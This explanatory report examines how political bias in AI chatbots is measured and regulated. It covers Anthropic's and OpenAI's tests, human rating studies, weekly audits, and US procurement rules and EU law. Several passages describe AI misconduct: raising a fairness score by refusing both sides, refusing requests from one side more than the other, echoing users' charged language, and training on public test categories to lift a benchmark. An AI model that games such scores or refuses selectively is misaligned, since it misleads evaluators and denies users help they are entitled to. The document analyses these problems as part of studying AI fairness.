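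In October Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no published pair count, grader or margin of error for those scores. In its own test with an outside judge, two Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. These results are encouraging but imprecise, since a model that passed 34 of 36 could have a true pass rate from about 81% to 99%.

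A model that scores 99% can still be seriously biased on a single subject. The test has nine pairs per topic on average, so a model that was unfair in every request about abortion would fail only 9 of 1,350 pairs and lose 0.7 percentage points. The headline score also doesn't show which party the failures favour. A model that fails 5% of pairs, or about 68, gets the same score whether those failures all favour one party or split evenly between the two.

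Paired Prompts may also miss modest differences in tone, because Anthropic's grader makes one overall judgement of each pair. Phan and colleagues score tone separately from helpfulness. They ask a model both to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism.

### When refusing looks fair

A grader that compares two refusals can reasonably call them similarly helpful, since neither is any help. If it does, a model can raise its score by refusing more often. Let *r* be the share of pairs in which the model refuses both sides, and *e* the share of the remaining pairs that it handles evenly:

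even-handedness = r + (1 − r) × e

A model that answers everything and treats 90% of pairs evenly scores 90%. If it starts refusing both sides in 60% of pairs and is no fairer in the rest, its score rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%. The table applies the formula to four invented models that each treat the two sides evenly in 90% of the pairs they answer in full.

| Model's behaviour in 100 pairs | Even-handedness | Responses refused | Difference in refusals between sides |
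|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 90% | 0% | 0 points |
| Refuses both sides in 60 pairs | 96% | 60% | 0 points |
| Refuses both sides in 10 pairs | 91% | 10% | 0 points |
| Refuses only conservatives in 20 pairs | 72% | 10% | 20 points |

The second model looks like the fairest of the four only if its refusals are ignored. An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses one side more often, since the last two models both refuse 10% of the time and only one of them discriminates. Anthropic's separate refusal score detects the second model's refusals, but it averages the two sides and so misses this difference. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's criteria to prompts in different languages, measures the difference by subtracting one side's refusal score from the other's. It does the same for hedging, which can reveal a model that writes confident letters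 for one side and heavily qualified ones for the other.

One-sided refusals can also account for much of a model's measured bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of cases, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. When the researchers excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises, the two models' bias scores fell substantially. Part of their measured bias therefore came from which scenarios they accepted, and a developer would need to fix that differently from a slanted analysis.

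### Claude and GPT-5 as graders

Anthropic had a Claude model grade Claude, which invites suspicion. The published ranking does not suggest crude favouritism, since Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade each model's responses to 250 prompts, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

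That 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these numbers, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic reports a κ of 0.55 between Claude and GPT-5, which it calls moderate, and 0.76 between two Claude models.

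The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic examined the disputed pairs by hand and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a response that only noted that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. It had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's stricter grading fits the published criteria better, because someone who asks for an argument and is told that opinions differ has not been helped. But because the graders disagreed, Llama's 66% depends partly on which one is used.

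Graders that agree with each other may still make the same mistakes. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Classifying articles is a different task from comparing two essays, but the result is a good reason to have people from several parties check a sample of any model's grades.

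### OpenAI's score from 0 to 1

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions that covers each topic in five wordings, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, one user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another complains that "our country is being invaded".

GPT-5 grades each answer for the five faults in OpenAI's rubric, such as amplifying the user's view or covering only one side, and gives a final score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. Unlike in Anthropic's approach, the grader can mark down an answer without comparing it with another. An assistant that inflamed liberals and conservatives equally could do well on Paired Prompts but would be marked down in OpenAI's test.

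OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models that GPT-5 improved on. These scores are averages, so a score of 0.1 could come from many slightly flawed answers or a few bad ones, and does not mean that one answer in ten is biased. Zero is not a realistic target, since even OpenAI's own reference answers did not achieve it.

When the models showed bias, they usually stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or echoed the user's charged language. They seldom refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

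OpenAI's test leaves out web search, which the company treats as a separate system. This is a large omission for elections. In April 2026, Anthropic asked two Claude models more than 600 questions about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, OpenAI's test covers few of the answers voters get about current candidates. The news sources OpenAI's models cite have also leaned left, so answers that use web search may well be more slanted than the ones OpenAI tested.

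### Fewer than one response in 10,000

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. OpenAI did not give a daily total, but at an assumed 3 billion responses a day, there would be up to 300,000 such responses a day, or about 110 million a year.

Most of those billions of responses concern recipes, code and homework, where there is little opportunity for political bias. The rate among political responses is more informative, and a rough estimate is possible using Anthropic's September figures for how many US conversations with Claude concern politics or elections. If ChatGPT's responses have the same mix, and all the biased ones fall within the category in question, the highest possible rates are:

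| Category | Share of all responses | Highest share that could be biased | Highest share of five-response conversations with a biased response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy and social issues | 5.75% | 0.17%, or 1 in 575 | 0.9% |
| Elections and voting only | 0.51% | 2%, or 1 in 51 | 9.4% |

The first row divides 0.01% by 5.75%. The last column assumes that bias in one response does not make bias more likely in the next. If biased responses cluster in the same conversations, there would be fewer affected conversations, but each affected conversation would be more slanted.

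The second row is an extreme case, because some of the biased responses must have concerned other political subjects. But even the limit in the first row is over 17 times OpenAI's headline rate. Both limits rely on conversations with Claude as a rough guide to ChatGPT's responses, and on GPT-5 to recognise bias. If GPT-5 missed half of the biased responses, the limits would double.

### Asking people instead

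Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let users decide what counts as slanted. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, without naming the models. Participants compared answers side by side, averaging about 18 comparisons each, for 180,126 judgements in all. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of those questions to the study.

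People saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

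Gemini also came first in Anthropic's November 2025 test, and GPT-5 came second from last, so the two methods rank these companies in broadly similar ways. Their results differ much more on how common slant is. One reason is that Paired Prompts tests whether a model argues each side equally well, while Westwood and colleagues' participants judged the answer to a single question. A model can write excellent essays for and against gun control on request, yet mention only the arguments for it when someone asks whether it works.

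In June 2026, The Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots on political questions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. However, the Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little space for a second side, so the figures probably overstate how one-sided the models are at normal length.

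Users are also poor at noticing slant in an assistant they use. The hidden instructions in the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla made the assistant seem only slightly more biased, and most people who wrote with Jakesch's opinionated autocomplete tool thought it was balanced. Westwood's participants could compare two answers to the same question, which gave them an advantage over both groups.

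### Fair, equal or accurate

Perceived balance, equal treatment and accuracy are different, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Suppose burglaries in a city fell by 12% last year. The mayor's supporters believe crime is falling, and the challenger's supporters believe it is rising. One voter from each group asks an assistant how the number of burglaries has changed.

| What the assistant answers | Accurate? | Same treatment for both? | Who is likely to find it fair? |
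|---|---|---|---|
| Tells both that burglaries fell by 12% | Yes | Yes | The mayor's supporter |
| Tells both that the evidence is mixed | No | Yes | Perhaps both |
| Tells each what they already believe | For one of them | No | Both |

A company that trained its assistant on users' own ratings of fairness could end up with the third behaviour. Westwood and colleagues avoid this by showing the same answers to people from both parties, but those raters could still reward the second answer over the first. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions about conflicting values rather than settled facts, so their results cannot show how a model handles a factual dispute.

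Mirrored tests have a similar weakness. Paired Prompts asks what research supports each of two opposing positions, and the grader looks for similar strength of evidence. If fifty good studies support one position and two support the other, an honest model should give unequal answers and may fail the pair. A model could pass by exaggerating the two studies. Anthropic's criteria include accuracy for explanations and analysis, but a grader asked only which response is more helpful may not check every citation.

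For factual questions, it would be better to first check accuracy against records or research that people can inspect, and then check whether users from different parties get the same facts. Public ratings are more useful for tone and for questions about values, where there is no list of correct answers.

### Watching week after week

A result can also go out of date soon after publication. Metaxa and Engler describe four properties of language models that make one-off audits unreliable. The models are dynamic, because random variation, new search results and unannounced updates change their answers. Their answers are ephemeral, since many disappear when the user closes the page. Companies embed the models in larger products, whose filters and search tools affect what users see. The answers are also becoming more personalised as assistants remember more about their users.

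Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, sends models the same queries about hundreds of social topics every week. It found signs that GPT-4.1 refused more requests about Israel in August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza. In September, it recorded a week-long rise in GPT-5's refusals of requests about abortion. Metaxa and Engler accept that such timing cannot prove that a company changed its policy.

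An audit on one random day of the year would have about a 1 in 52 chance of falling in any particular week. Four audits in different weeks would raise that to 1 in 13. Researchers can't do the audit afterwards, because they can't test ChatGPT as it was last October with new questions. To study whether assistants affected turnout in 2026, political scientists need answers recorded at the time.

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. A project that tracked 300 topics would make 15,600 weekly comparisons a year. If random variation alone triggered an alarm in 1% of them, the project would get about 156 false alarms. Researchers can reduce that number by repeating the queries as soon as a refusal rate jumps, or by treating a change as real only if several related questions show it.

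Weekly monitoring with a fixed set of queries from an account with no history shows how answers to a new user change over time, but not what the assistant tells a user who mentioned a church, a union job or a son in the army three months ago. To study this personalisation, researchers need either test accounts with realistic histories or conversations that real users agree to share. Metaxa and Engler doubt that companies will readily provide the data, because social media companies have restricted access to theirs. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

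### A test of civic use

The two companies' tests mostly use short, one-off requests about national US political issues. People who use assistants for civic tasks may talk to them for half an hour about a county judge, with search and memory switched on, or ask for a letter to send in their own name. A fuller test would need to reproduce these conditions.

Tests of political neutrality should include long conversations, because an assistant's answers may get worse as a conversation continues. In Anthropic's April tests of election safeguards, two Claude models responded appropriately to 99.8% and 100% of single requests, but to 90% and 94% of simulated multi-turn influence operations. The longer tests contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of length, a test could ask the same question at the start of one conversation and at the end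 of another. Simulated voters with opposing politics could also press for a recommendation, as NPR's reporters did, while graders record when the assistant gives one and to which voters.

Judicial races and ballot measures deserve extra weight because, as Anthropic found, people are more likely to want help choosing in them. Paired Prompts gives all its topics equal weight and includes no races. For two little-known judges, the test could ask the same question 100 times. If the assistant always picked one of the two but had no preference between them, it would name each judge between 40 and 60 times in about 95% of such tests. A split of 80 to 20 would mean it was steering voters towards one candidate. The researchers would then need to find out whether it had a good reason, such as the voter's stated priorities, or had just found more about that candidate online. An assistant that found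 almost nothing about either judge should get credit for telling the voter so.

To test the effect of memory, researchers could create three accounts, one with a history of conservative remarks, one with liberal remarks and one with no history, and use each to ask what a ballot measure does. The facts should be the same, although the assistant could reasonably emphasise different effects if the user had asked it to. To test live search, researchers should save the pages the assistant retrieves and give them to the model again. If the new answers are balanced and the originals were not, the cause is probably random variation or the way the product handles the pages. If both lean the same way, researchers can replace the pages with a balanced set to see whether the sources are responsible.

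A letter written for one side should not be balanced, so drafts need a different measure. Testers could ask people to rate their own support for a proposal from 0 to 100, then ask readers to guess that rating from the AI's draft. Suppose one person's rating is 70 and readers guess 78, while another's is 30 and readers guess 24. The drafts made the two people seem 8 and 6 points further from the middle than they were, so the assistant exaggerated their views by 7 points on average. Measured in the direction of support, the shifts were +8 and −6, which average +1, so the assistant barely favoured either side. An assistant could therefore favour neither side and still exaggerate people's views, and a mirrored test would miss this if the exaggeration was equal on both sides. DOCKETBench cannot measure it either, because it compares models' comments with those of an entire public.

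Such a test would be expensive. Fifty races, three user histories and 20 repetitions come to 3,000 conversations per assistant. With ten responses in each, there would be 30,000 to grade. A language model would have to do most of the grading, while people from different parties checked a sample. Election records would be used to settle factual questions.

The organisers should also keep some of the questions secret. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 new training pairs from the categories and task types in Anthropic's public test. They did so openly, for research, but a company could use the same method to raise its assistant's score without making the assistant fairer in other conversations. Local ballots offer some protection, because each election brings new candidates and measures that nobody could have trained on.

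## What does the law require of assistants that discuss politics?

No US federal law requires ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to be politically neutral when members of the public use them, though the federal government requires neutrality in the language models it buys. From December 2027, the European Union will apply rules to AI systems meant to influence voters, but it is unclear whether those rules cover general-purpose chatbots.

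### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
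- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily find out about them.

A vendor can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. But the order also requires models to be neutral, without exception. If a vendor openly gave its model partisan instructions, it could cite the disclosure provision in its defence, and the agency could cite the neutrality requirement against it.

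The order covers only AI models the government buys, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace. It therefore does not protect a voter who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race at home. It could still affect that voter indirectly if a company changed its model for everyone instead of giving agencies a version with a separate system prompt.

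State laws on AI in elections mostly target deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video of candidates, so they would rarely apply to a chatbot's written answer.

### What a vendor has to show

The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

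None of these has to include a test for political bias. An agency may ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of tests with paired political prompts, and the memo suggests that models used by the public may need extra documentation. The vendor gives all this to the agency, which does not have to publish it. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors in effect assess themselves, because the memo does not require an independent evaluation.

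The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts the memo's requirements into a contract clause. Contractors must test for ideological bias, check compliance every year and give the department a summary on request. If the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice, and the contractor has a set period to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract. Under the executive order, a vendor whose contract ends this way must also pay for decommissioning the model.

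The department's clause is stricter than the order on one point. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, while the clause says a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. A model that leans left only because its training text did might comply with the order's ban and still violate the clause. The clause's neutrality requirement can also conflict with its demand for accuracy, because an accurate model has to disfavour the view that vaccines cause autism.

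### A weaker clause for other agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 rewriting its own version. Its March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the two principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft removed that qualification, so contractors had to ensure compliance.

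Many contractors resell other companies' models or build products on them. A trade coalition told the GSA that these contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it no longer bans partisan judgments and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually and objectively. The clause also caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order's value.

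The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The wording may change again because the GSA plans a formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

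| Text | What it requires on political slant |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them |
| Department of Energy clause, spring 2026 | No systematic favouring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the cause |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The contractor must ensure that the model follows both principles |
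| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts to make answers factual and objective, with government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |

### Enforcement so far

By late 2026, agencies had mainly produced guidance and contract language. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them templates they could adapt (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract because a model was politically biased. The GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes in early 2026, but Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) links this to a different dispute. The government had designated the company a supply chain risk after it objected to Pentagon terms, including one that allowed any lawful government use of its models.

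The government's treatment of Grok raises doubts about whether it will apply the rule evenly. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the Office of Management and Budget that buying or using Grok violated the executive order, citing the chatbot's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok reports that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action against xAI and was expanding its use of Grok.

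There may be a legal explanation. xAI signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memo came out, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" or before extending them. xAI could therefore supply Grok until about March 2027 without accepting a neutrality clause. Hickok wants agencies to review all existing contracts now and suspend any vendor that cannot comply.

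### Is a chatbot "intended" to influence voters?

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register them in an EU database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

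Whether a general chatbot falls into this category depends largely on the word "intended". The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertises a chatbot as a voting adviser would probably be covered, although it could argue that the chatbot informs voters rather than influencing them. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not covered because the company offers it as a general assistant. On that reading, a small voting adviser with carefully chosen sources would have more duties than a chatbot that gives millions of people the same kind of advice.

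Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, after a test in which the chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time. It objected that nobody could check how the chatbots reached their recommendations, and it called on providers to prevent their use for voting advice.

The best argument a regulator could make for treating such chatbots as high-risk is that voting advice has become one of their purposes if a company knows that people ask its chatbot how to vote and lets it recommend parties. But the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider can expect but did not intend. The text therefore seems to favour the companies, at least until a regulator or court decides otherwise. A business that turns a general model into a voting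 adviser is in a weaker position, because changing a system's purpose can make that business responsible for the high-risk duties.

Other European rules apply however this question is settled. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to democratic processes. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

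The Digital Services Act sets more specific duties concerning elections for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Their operators must assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data. Google Search has been designated, so the duties extend to its AI summaries. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, but a service has to comply only after the Commission designates it. The law does not require political neutrality, so a company could let its chatbot compare parties or even recommend one, provided it had dealt adequately with the risks.

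### If the government defines neutrality

The executive order gives critics reason to suspect a slant. The only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. When Trump signed it, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). The Office of Management and Budget dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle. The clause that binds the Department of Energy's contractors names no ideology either, so it is more even-handed than the order.

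A vendor may still worry about how officials will apply it. Suppose someone asks whether employers respond differently to CVs that are identical except for the name. Researchers can test this, and a truthful model should report what they found. But if the finding suggests unconscious bias, an official could call the answer ideological. In NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, asks how a contract can enforce truthfulness if whoever is in power decides what is true.

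Four advocacy groups made a similar objection to the GSA's June draft. As EPIC (2026) summarises it, the government would have tested models against its own benchmarks without defining the standard they had to meet. Developers might then have changed their models to suit a particular administration. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, told Will that the final clause leaves less room for this, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

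A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would raise a bigger free-speech problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. If the answers are protected, such a law would probably be unconstitutional.

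The government has more freedom as a customer, because it has to choose some product and can ask for one that suits its work. But in a 2013 case about funding for work on HIV, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt its views as a condition of receiving money, because this affected what they said outside the programme it was paying for. By the same logic, an agency could probably insist on a neutral model for its own helpline, but it would have a much weaker legal case for cancelling the contract because the company's public chatbot had criticised the president.

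### If companies decide

Leaving the matter to companies avoids government control of speech, but the companies still choose how their models answer. Metaxa and Engler argue that developers' choices reflect their leaders' goals and "the prevailing political headwinds", and that many of their methods are opaque to the public. They also cite a Stanford index that shows a meaningful decline in AI developers' transparency.

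Competition is only a partial remedy because, although people can switch if they dislike an assistant's politics, most users in the experiments on biased assistants barely noticed the bias. Political pressure can also influence assistants without any law. A company that wants federal contracts might quietly adjust its public chatbot to please the administration, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary update.

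The two dangers are connected, because the less the public knows about how a company sets its model's politics, the more easily a government can influence those decisions in secret.

### Requiring openness instead

A law could avoid defining neutrality by requiring companies to show how they pursue it. Under the executive order, vendors can already be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results. If companies had to publish the same material, voters and journalists could judge it for themselves. A company could still offer a conservative or socialist assistant, but it would have to disclose the assistant's instructions.

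Even disclosure rules can conflict with free-speech law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring companies to publish the instructions they already give their assistants would be easier to defend than one requiring them to explain their positions on controversial subjects.

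Published rules also need outside checks, since a company may not follow them. The Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits and gives approved researchers access to data, offers a model. For AI that the government buys, Hickok's organisation has proposed independent evaluation of vendors' claims and a public register of the systems. It also wants a public channel for complaints, because they now often go only to the vendor. These measures would let outsiders see whether officials were treating Grok more leniently than its rivals.

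Agencies that test for bias could publish their criteria before they award a contract, which would make it harder for officials to invent a standard after seeing an answer they disliked. Agencies should also have to identify the answers behind any finding of bias and let the vendor challenge the finding before an independent reviewer.

Legislators who want binding rules on the content of assistants' answers could start with voting procedure. They could require assistants to link to the official election site whenever someone asks about a registration deadline or polling place. Enforcing the rule wouldn't require them to define political neutrality, and voters could use the link to check the answer before the deadline.
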